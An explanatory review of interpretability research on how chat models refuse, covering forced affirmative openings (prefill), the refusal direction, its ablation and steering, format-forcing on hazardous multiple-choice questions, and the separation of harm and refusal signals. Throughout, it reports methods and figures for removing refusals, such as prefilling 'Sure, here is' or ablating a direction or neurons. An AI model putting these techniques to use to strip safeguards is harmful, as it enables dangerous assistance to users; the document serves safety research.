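# How a language model's tendency to answer interacts with its internal refusal signal

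## What is a response prior, and how could it act on refusal?

Chat models are language models that developers have tuned to hold a conversation, and most of them refuse some requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, and the model replied that it could not create content that defames anyone. If someone writes the first words of the model's reply for it, such as "Sure, here is", and lets it continue, the model often complies with requests of this kind instead of refusing.

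Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on 100 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The model refused all 100 when it wrote its own first words, but only 3 when the reply already began with agreement. Of the replies that were not refusals, 94% contained coherent harmful content. Larger models still refused more often than the small one when the reply began with agreement, but their refusal rates also fell, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters). These are open models from 2024, so the figures show that the effect exists but not how large it is in current products.

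An affirmative opening is the first words of a reply when they signal compliance. If someone other than the model has written them, they are also called a forced opening, or prefill. The request is the same with and without the opening, so the change in behaviour must come from the model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. This is one example of a response prior, a tendency towards a kind of reply (agreeing, continuing, answering in a set format) that does not depend on whether the request is harmful. Researchers who look inside chat models have also found an internal signal that accompanies refusal and that they can weaken or strengthen. When a response prior leads the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the prior might lower this signal, outweigh it, or bring the model into a state where the signal no longer affects whether it refuses.

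### How a chat model arrives at its next word

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this process produces the whole reply, and the architecture has no separate step for deciding whether to answer.

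Almost all chat models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a numerical code for the token. Every layer adds to it twice. First the attention heads, which work in parallel, bring in information from other positions: each head computes a weight for every position it can see and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at its own position and adds the result. For position i and one layer, leaving out some details of scaling:

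x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and the layer's output is x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position i into the logits for token i + 1. The final vector is a sum, so researchers can ask what a single head or layer contributed to it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central to research on the internal computations of neural networks.

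Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn starts. The tokens of the request and the template occupy the prompt positions, and the tokens of the reply occupy the response positions. The model computes the logits for the reply's first token at the last prompt position. Under a forced opening, the model still computes those logits, and they may still favour a refusal, but the imposed token replaces whatever the model would have chosen.

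In the formula above, the attention term for position i contains only positions 1 to i, which is known as causal attention. In the first layer, the vector at position i therefore depends only on the first i tokens. In the second layer it depends on first-layer vectors that themselves depend only on those tokens, and so on up to the last layer. So nothing written into the reply can alter an activation at a prompt position. As Kwon points out, the model's reading of the request there is bit-for-bit identical with and without the forced opening, and its survival is a consequence of the architecture, not an experimental finding. The forced opening can change activations only at response positions. An instruction about the format of the answer, however, is part of the prompt, so it can change every activation after it, including the one at the last prompt position.

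### What the usual experiments can and cannot prove

A linear probe is a small classifier. Researchers record a model's activations while it reads many requests, label each request (as harmful or harmless, for example), and fit a weighted sum of the activation's components that predicts the label. High accuracy proves that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it, because the researcher has attached the probe from outside. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this as a main limitation of the method. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for the truth of factual statements. They split the model's activations into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false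 answers. Removing the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random. So if a probe classifies a request as harmful but the model complies, that does not prove that anything in the model was pushing its output towards refusal.

In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's computation and checks whether its behaviour is impaired. The researcher can set an attention head's output to zero, replace it with its average, or use directional ablation, which removes from each activation the component along one direction: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ has length one. Arditi and colleagues applied this formula to the refusal direction, the direction in the residual stream along which average activations on harmful and harmless requests differ. If refusals stop, the model needed something the researcher removed, although the ablation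 may also have removed unrelated information. If refusals continue, the researcher can conclude very little because, as Barez and colleagues warn, redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. In one measured case, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

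Steering adds a chosen vector v to the model's activations x as it runs, giving x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction as v and got Gemma 7B IT to refuse to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. This shows that adding v can cause refusal, but not whether ordinary refusals arise the same way or whether other directions would work as well. Barez and colleagues add that the vector may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. Steering experiments also need to control for the effect of simply disturbing the activations. Kwon took a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model judges a request harmful, and added it at the response positions after a forced opening. This restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests. Random vectors of the same length restored it on 14% on average,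 and the most effective of the 24 random vectors restored it on 60%.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that refuses into a run that complies tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore refusal; copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If refusal requires both components A and B, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one stops the refusal. If either component is enough, restoring one brings refusal back, but disrupting only one has no effect. *Refusal mechanisms*, a write-up of early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, gives an example of this second case, in which six attention heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs from a harmful request into a harmless one at double strength,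 the model refused outright to explain how to make a pie. When they overwrote or ablated the same heads on harmful requests, the model still refused.

Patching can also restore a behavior for reasons unrelated to the information being copied. Kwon replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the start of the response with an average from harmful requests, and refusal returned on every request. An average from harmless requests had the same effect, so the result was not evidence that the vector carried information about harm. Any change of that size disrupted the continuation. A finer variant, path patching, lets the copied activation reach only one later component, which shows whether one part of the model affects another directly or through other parts.

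### Four priors that are easy to confuse

The phrase "eagerness to comply" covers at least four tendencies in a model, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The pull of an affirmative opening is a model's tendency to comply once its reply has signalled compliance. *Jailbroken* (2023) traced some failures of safety training to competing objectives and used openings as its example. A prompt can include a harmless-looking instruction about how to start the reply. Training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it and then continues from a compliant first sentence. In this case the model generates the opening itself, and the instruction could already have changed its activations at the prompt. A forced opening is inserted into the reply directly, without such an instruction and without the model generating it.

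A model can continue a text coherently without agreeing to the request in it. Next-token training rewards text that fits what precedes it, and Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* that this leaves models with a drive to continue whatever has begun. In their experiments on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moving a short cue within the chat template, without changing the request, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers.

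Some of Kwon's control runs help to distinguish these two priors. On harmful requests, Kwon forced the model to begin its reply with either "Here's a fun fact:", which agrees to nothing, or the start of an offer to write a poem. The model refused at most 7% of the time after either opening, so starting a reply on any subject removes refusals about as well as starting one that agrees. But none of the replies after the poem opening gave harmful instructions, compared with 47% after "Sure, here is", a difference that refusal counts alone would not show. Removing the refusal produces harmful help only if the opening leads back to the request.

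When a prompt demands a particular answer format, a model's tendency to comply can lead it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reworded the questions where necessary to make sense without the options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a substantial share of these open versions. When the prompt demanded a letter, the model almost always gave one, and it was right about as often on questions it usually refused as on questions it never refused. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop in refusals, whether it appeared in the user's turn or in the system turn, where developers put standing instructions. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports similar cases in which models refuse an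 open request but, when forced to choose, select a harmful option and justify it. A bare letter reveals much less than a written explanation, so a lost refusal in the benchmark is less serious than one in conversation.

The fourth tendency is a default answer to yes-or-no questions, and it may not favour agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models classification questions about legal texts, using several wordings. In English, replacing a neutral choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still leaned towards "no" when the question took the form "Do you disagree …?", where "no" expresses agreement. The bias is towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreement, and it doesn't explain why "Sure, here is" works.

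### Suppression, competition and bypass

Any of these priors could defeat refusal through suppression, competition or bypass. In suppression, the prior lowers the refusal signal. In competition, the signal stays at full strength, but the prior outweighs it when the model picks the next token. Deng and colleagues explain their results as competition, and *Jailbroken* applies the same idea to training in its account of competing objectives. In bypass, the model continues from a state in which it does not use the signal, however strong the signal is. Bypass would be possible under shallow alignment, in which safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply.

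A toy calculation helps to keep the three apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no model. Let s be the strength of the refusal signal, p the prior's pull towards answering, and g how far the current position uses the signal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The refusal margin is

m = g·s − p,

and the model refuses when m is above zero. The margin has a real counterpart in *Refusal mechanisms*, where the researchers scored refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the last prompt position. In the normal case g = 1, s = 5 and p = 2, so m = 3 and the model refuses. Each of the other cases changes one number.

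| Case | g | s | p | Margin m | m after adding 4 to s | m with p set to its normal 2 | m with p set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Suppression | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Competition | 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Bypass | 0 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Adding 4 to s represents steering along the refusal direction. This restores refusal under both suppression and competition, with a margin of 3 in each case. Any addition above 1 is enough in either case, so successful steering alone doesn't show whether the signal was weakened or outweighed. It does count against pure bypass, where strengthening the signal has no effect. To distinguish suppression from competition, a researcher has to measure s before steering, which is 1 under suppression and a normal 5 under competition.

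Reducing p can test for competition, but the result depends on the size of the reduction. Returning the pull to its normal level restores refusal only under competition. Removing the pull entirely also restores refusal under suppression, because even a weak refusal signal is enough when nothing opposes it. The same ambiguity affects experiments that set whole attention heads to zero, as Deng and colleagues did when they sorted heads into those that support refusal and those that support continuation. If refusals increase after heads are zeroed, those heads were contributing to the pull towards an answer. Showing that their contribution was larger than usual, or that the refusal signal was intact, requires separate evidence.

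A real model also has a separate reading of s at every position, and under a forced opening the readings at the prompt positions cannot change. An intact reading there is compatible with all three hypotheses, so any evidence for or against suppression has to come from the response positions. Even if the reading at those positions is low, something may have pushed the signal down, or the signal may never have reached them from the prompt. The second case is closer to bypass, but steering at the response positions would supply the missing signal and so would look like a rescue from suppression. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the signal's path from the prompt to the response positions, for instance by path patching or by cutting attention between particular positions.

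The three can also combine. With s = 3 and p = 4, the margin is −1, although either change alone would have left it at 1 and the refusal in place. A signal can also be both weak and unused, as with s = 1, g = 0 and p = 2. Restoring s to 5 leaves the margin at −2, and restoring g to 1 raises it only to −1, but restoring both raises it to 3. An experimenter who patched one thing at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) make the general point in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching a single site generally cannot test whether a component's measured effect would survive a change elsewhere, and that the remedy is to intervene on both sites together. Such interactions need not be large. In the one circuit where they ran the direct test, which handles names in the small model GPT-2 and is unrelated to refusal, altering an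 upstream head changed a head's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size.

The multiple-choice experiments of Epifantsev and colleagues illustrate these ambiguities. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version. It was 0.035 to 0.038 when the prompt required a letter as the answer, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Suppression would produce this drop, and causal attention does not rule it out, because the format instruction is in the prompt. However, cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation, so an instruction that added a large component in some other direction would also lower the figure, even if the refusal component stayed the same.

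The same researchers then ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Both effects were weaker in Qwen3-8B. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers interpret these results as direct evidence that choosing an answer competes with refusing. But by the arithmetic above, weakening the pull towards answering would also help a refusal signal that had been suppressed, and refusal was still unlikely at 0.05.

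## What does the refusal direction do?

The refusal direction starts out as the difference between two averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each of their chat models on harmful requests and on harmless everyday instructions, 128 of each, and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the request. For each layer and each of these positions they computed

r = μ − ν,

where μ is the mean activation on the harmful requests and ν the mean on the harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tried every candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and kept one. They wanted a vector that stopped refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, with as little other change in behaviour as possible. So they chose the vector for its control over refusal, and it need not be the one that best describes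 how the model refuses.

They removed the direction by ablating r̂, the unit-length version of r, in every layer and at every position in the prompt and response. To add the direction, they used the full vector r at every position, but only in the layer it came from. This shifts the activations on a harmless request by the average gap between activations on harmless and harmful requests.

The tests covered 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced these refusals and produced unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. A permanent edit to the weights, which has exactly the same effect as ablation, left most abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by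 between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Later researchers have reproduced the main effect, though not always at full strength. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating such a direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of benign ones at zero.

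Even in the original experiments, some models withheld harmful content after the refusal direction was removed. The edited Llama-2 7B produced harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in HarmBench, another benchmark, when it had no system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B showed no such gap between results with and without a system prompt.

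Arditi and colleagues also warn that it is unclear what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect under intervention, but it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Their method could not distinguish these possibilities because the models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Both claims depend on how they intervened. Their ablation removes the component along r̂ from activations at every layer and position, and models then rarely refuse. This doesn't show at which layer or token the component matters, and other parts of the model may be just as necessary.

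Removing the refusal direction at every layer can reduce a model's tendency to refuse much more than removing it at one layer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are above zero when the reply is more likely than not to open with a refusal. The average on 64 harmful prompts was 4.9. Removing the direction at layer 15 alone, at every prompt position, lowered the average to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered it to −12.6. Other layers may also write along this direction, in which case removing it at one layer misses part of the signal. Removing it at every layer may also damage more of the computation unrelated to refusal.

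The claim that r is sufficient for refusal needs a similar qualification. Adding r makes an otherwise intact model refuse, but this depends on the later layers turning the added signal into the words of a refusal.

There is also a problem with treating zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations can lie far from zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component along r̂ averages 10 on harmless requests and 16 on harmful ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which is further from the harmless average than the harmful average is. Their alternative sets the component relative to a reference point:

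x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·ν) + αr.

With α = 0 the component takes its average value for harmless requests, and with α = 1 its average value for harmful ones. A function with a constant term like this is called affine. The method steered refusal in ten models, though not perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, control was most complete with α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. The reference point mattered most in a language model built on RWKV, which is a recurrent architecture rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made that model produce gibberish, while the affine version gave coherent, compliant text. So even when ablation works in a transformer, it doesn't necessarily return the model to the state it is in when it reads a harmless request.

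### One direction or many?

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions for safety-related refusals were closer to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

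Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The researchers assembled 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, balanced so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts that called for refusal and 93–100% on the benign ones. These figures alone are weak evidence that the directions are interchangeable, because a model that refuses almost everything leaves little room for them to differ. Weaker steering gives better evidence, because the two refusal rates still rose together, although some of the non-safety directions needed more steering. In Qwen-7B-Chat, however, the direction for incomplete questions left both rates at about 50%.

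The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person made it point out that it is not human, and directions from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion.

Differences between the categories were much clearer under ablation. On a test set covering all 11 categories, removing a single category's direction from Gemma turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81%. Removing the mixed direction turned 70% in Llama-3-8B and 87% in Qwen-7B, although a few single-category directions came much closer to the mixed direction in Qwen than in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a component. They also report that ablating a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with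 the low single-category figures for Gemma.

Mixing could help because averaging keeps what the categories share and dilutes what is specific to each. As a rough calculation, if 11 vectors of length one each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to every other, their average has a cosine similarity of √((1 + 10 × 0.5)/11), or about 0.74, to each of them. Ablating one of the vectors leaves 87% of the length of any other, while ablating the average leaves 67%. Arditi and colleagues also mixed prompts from several collections of harmful requests, which may be one reason their single direction worked so widely.

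Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared component. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They found a small set of features that was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger set that was specific to particular topics or styles. The evidence comes from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the autoencoder analysis covers only two of them.

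Averages over prompts can also miss directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until it had the desired effects. Ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless requests had to leave the output unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions of directions. For vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, they required every combination

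r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ negative and at least one positive,

to control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the smaller models, more of the directions inside the larger cones worked badly.

The directions in a cone could all influence the same mechanism, even though the cone's basis vectors are at right angles. Ablating a direction v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that point in the model. But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs may contain less of r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened another, perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either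 one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

Several directions came close to meeting the criterion and still controlled refusal, though those found later in the search were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together made the model comply more often, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the direction from averages. Ablating several directions from averages at different layers did not increase compliance in this way. These results are good evidence that the refusal mechanism has more than one part, but weaker evidence about how the model refuses without intervention, because the search selects any vector that changes the output in the right way. All the searches also used the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the direction from averages.

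Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, further broke down the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT by fitting two directions. One separates harmful requests from neutral questions, and the other separates questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt, from neutral questions. The two were about 75° apart. The harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a refusal direction computed by Arditi and colleagues' method, and the self-reference direction had a similarity of 0.24.

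Setting 250 autoencoder features associated with the harm direction to zero cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. Setting features associated with the self-reference direction to zero cut refusals of questions about itself from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. However, in many of the cases no longer counted as refusals, the model dropped the refusal wording but still deflected the question instead of answering it.

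The same researchers added a harm direction while the model was answering questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was at most 2.2. So a direction can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. The prompt sets were very small, with 10 prompts per category for fitting the directions and 10 to 20 for most tests.

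### How a spread-out computation can have one control point

Because the residual stream is a sum, so is its component along r̂:

r̂·x = r̂·e + Σ r̂·o_c,

where e is the token's initial code and o_c is the output of attention or an MLP in an earlier layer. Many of these outputs can contribute a little each, and ablation removes their total in a single step. If the later layers respond to the total, a researcher can control refusal without knowing which parts of the model produced it.

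Quite different concerns can raise the refusal signal, depending on the request. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the signal backwards in Gemma-2-2b-it, using three handwritten prompts that the model normally answered. For a prompt about a strategy for hugging someone, a feature for sexual content had the strongest influence on the refusal direction. Adding this feature made the model refuse on the grounds that it could not generate sexually explicit material. For a question about testing bacteria in a laboratory, a feature for infectious disease led to a refusal that mentioned dangerous pathogens.

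In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured which components matter by ablating the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP components. They tested four models, including Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both from 2025. Ablating the direction from only 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer achieved 88% to 101% of the effect of ablating it from the residual stream at that layer. Attention components made the largest individual contributions. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and the outputs of two MLPs in Qwen3-4B pointed against the refusal direction.

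The outputs of these subsets added up to only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest came from many small contributions by other components. Treating only the components outside the subset had almost no effect in two of the models but a moderate one in Qwen3-4B, where the signal seems to be more redundant. Restricting the ablation to the subset also reduced side effects. In Phi-4-Mini, ablating the direction from every earlier component lowered the MMLU score by 22 points, compared with 2 points for the selected components. The direction evidently overlaps with information that this model needs for other tasks.

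Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested directly whether spread-out computation passes through the refusal direction. They took the 3,000 connections between components that contributed most to the refusal signal at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and replaced the values these connections carried with values from a run without the refusal direction. The log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7, but stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 when they did the same to random sets of connections. They then restored only the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, which is one number at each prompt token, and left the replaced values in place. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

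This is strong evidence that the direction can be used to control refusal, but the experiment's design made that result more likely. The researchers had selected the connections for their contribution to the component along this direction, so damage to anything else was likely to be limited. In their parallel experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a direction gave substantial control over the behaviour but explained only part of it. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced the model's sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. But swapping the component along that direction between runs with sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions removed only 30% of the difference in the model's preferences. The researchers did not make the same comparison between natural inputs for refusal, so the corresponding figure is unknown.

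Switching off a small set of individual neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP, can also reduce refusals. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared each neuron's activation at the end of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. They selected the 0.1% with the largest average differences, left out neurons that were active on almost any prompt, and set the remaining selected neurons to zero. On 100 harmful requests, refusals fell by more than half in six of eight Llama and Qwen chat models, for example from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B. They fell less in the other two, from 84% to 47% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

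The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the requests in this comparison but 43% in another on the same benchmark. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the smaller set of prompts they used to find the neurons, but that choice cannot affect an unmodified model. Refusals also fell by more than half in all eight models in the other comparison, so the general result holds whichever baseline is right.

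The neurons were concentrated in roughly the last 10% of layers, while researchers usually extract the refusal direction near the middle of the model. That may explain how a few neurons can matter so much even though Siu and colleagues found that the MLP contributions were diffuse. The earlier MLPs help build up the signal, and the late neurons may help turn it into a refusal. Nobody has tested this link by restoring the direction while the neurons are off, or the reverse. Base models, which have not had chat training, contain similar neurons in the same late layers, but changing them altered the subject of the text, not whether the model refused. Chat training seems to have given an existing distinction between harmful and benign text a new effect on behaviour.

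### Models with no single control point

The original result came from chat models that answer immediately, and it does not carry over fully to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction cleanly removed refusal in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating one taken from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model's output became incoherent.

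Part of the reason may be that the refusal is also in the text the model has already written. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering with the original chain of thought, with no chain of thought, and with a new one written under steering. The original chain of thought weakened the effect of steering unless the model could rewrite it. A compliant chain of thought written under steering also influenced the final answer after steering stopped. Changing the activations in these models doesn't change the earlier words, which the model reads again at every later token.

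### What direct manipulation leaves open

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the refusal signal themselves. In the toy calculation's margin, m = g·s − p, ablation lowers s and steering raises it. The results show that s matters, at least in many chat models. They don't show whether an affirmative opening or a required answer format changes s, or acts on p or g instead. Arditi and colleagues did find that appending an optimised string to requests lowered the signal in one small model, but the string was part of the prompt.

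A forced opening acts only at response positions, and most of the evidence about the refusal direction comes from other positions. Researchers usually extract the direction at the end of the prompt. When they ablate it at every position, they cannot tell whether refusal stopped because the signal was missing from the prompt, the response or both. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured log-odds for the reply's first token, which a forced opening replaces. Kwon searched for a comparable direction over the first four generated positions and found none that restored refusal when added. The signal that controls the start of a reply may therefore be a poor guide to what could still stop the model a few words later.

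## Is judging a request harmful the same as refusing it?

To test whether the refusal direction represents harm or refusal itself, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. None of the requests used wording designed to get around safety training.

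The researchers read activations at two prompt positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template after it. The model has seen the whole request at both positions. But when they left out the template tokens after the instruction, the models refused markedly fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms at those few tokens, at least in some cases.

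At each position the researchers formed two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. With c₁ and c₂ as the centres of these groups, the score

d(x) = cos(x, c₁) − cos(x, c₂)

is positive when an activation x is closer to the refused harmful requests. They then checked where the unusual cases fell.

| Unusual case | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
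|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by harm, while those at the end of the template group by what the model is about to do. The researchers also tested the other template tokens and the two tokens just before the end of the instruction, but found no position among these where both kinds of unusual case grouped by harm in every model.

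Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the result at the last template token. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one will answer it, and the request's activation will lie among those of harmless requests. The activations there could therefore still be grouped by the model's judgment of harm, which is sometimes wrong.

### Two directions, and what the angle between them proves

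Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last token of the instruction instead of the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Steering along either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them. The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, raises the possibility that harms such as fraud and disinformation share no direction at all, and that any apparent shared direction comes from the style of the requests.

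The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27, and they saw a similar structure in five model families. Researchers often take the refusal direction from the middle layers, so in many studies it may overlap substantially with the harmfulness direction.

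A large angle is also weak evidence that two directions represent different things. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted one direction to activations pooled over the whole request and another to activations at the last template token. The two directions were about 73° apart on average in four small chat models. Yet each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.91 or higher, even on the activations used to fit the other. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. The extraction method changed the direction a great deal, but both directions carried information about harm.

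Removing refusal and checking whether harm can still be detected in the model's activations gives firmer evidence. Llorente-Saguer tested published versions of four small chat models with the refusal direction removed from their weights. A probe detected harmful requests about equally well in the edited and unedited models, with AUROC scores within 0.003 of each other. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harm signal largely unchanged. These results show that information about harm remains in the models, but not that the models still use it.

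Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But on Llorente-Saguer's test, which used plainly worded prompts, Latent Guard caught 58% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%.

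### A question that reverses yes and no

In an ordinary conversation, a model opens with a refusal if it judges a request harmful and with agreement if it judges the request harmless. So if a vector makes the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, the output doesn't show whether the vector made the request seem dangerous or made refusing words more likely.

Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task so that the two explanations predict different answers. The prompt contains a description of what a user wants to do, the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is the accepting word for a harmful request and the refusing word for a harmless one, because "Certainly" here means that the request could cause harm, not that the model will help with it.

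The researchers' worked examples are a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | Without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

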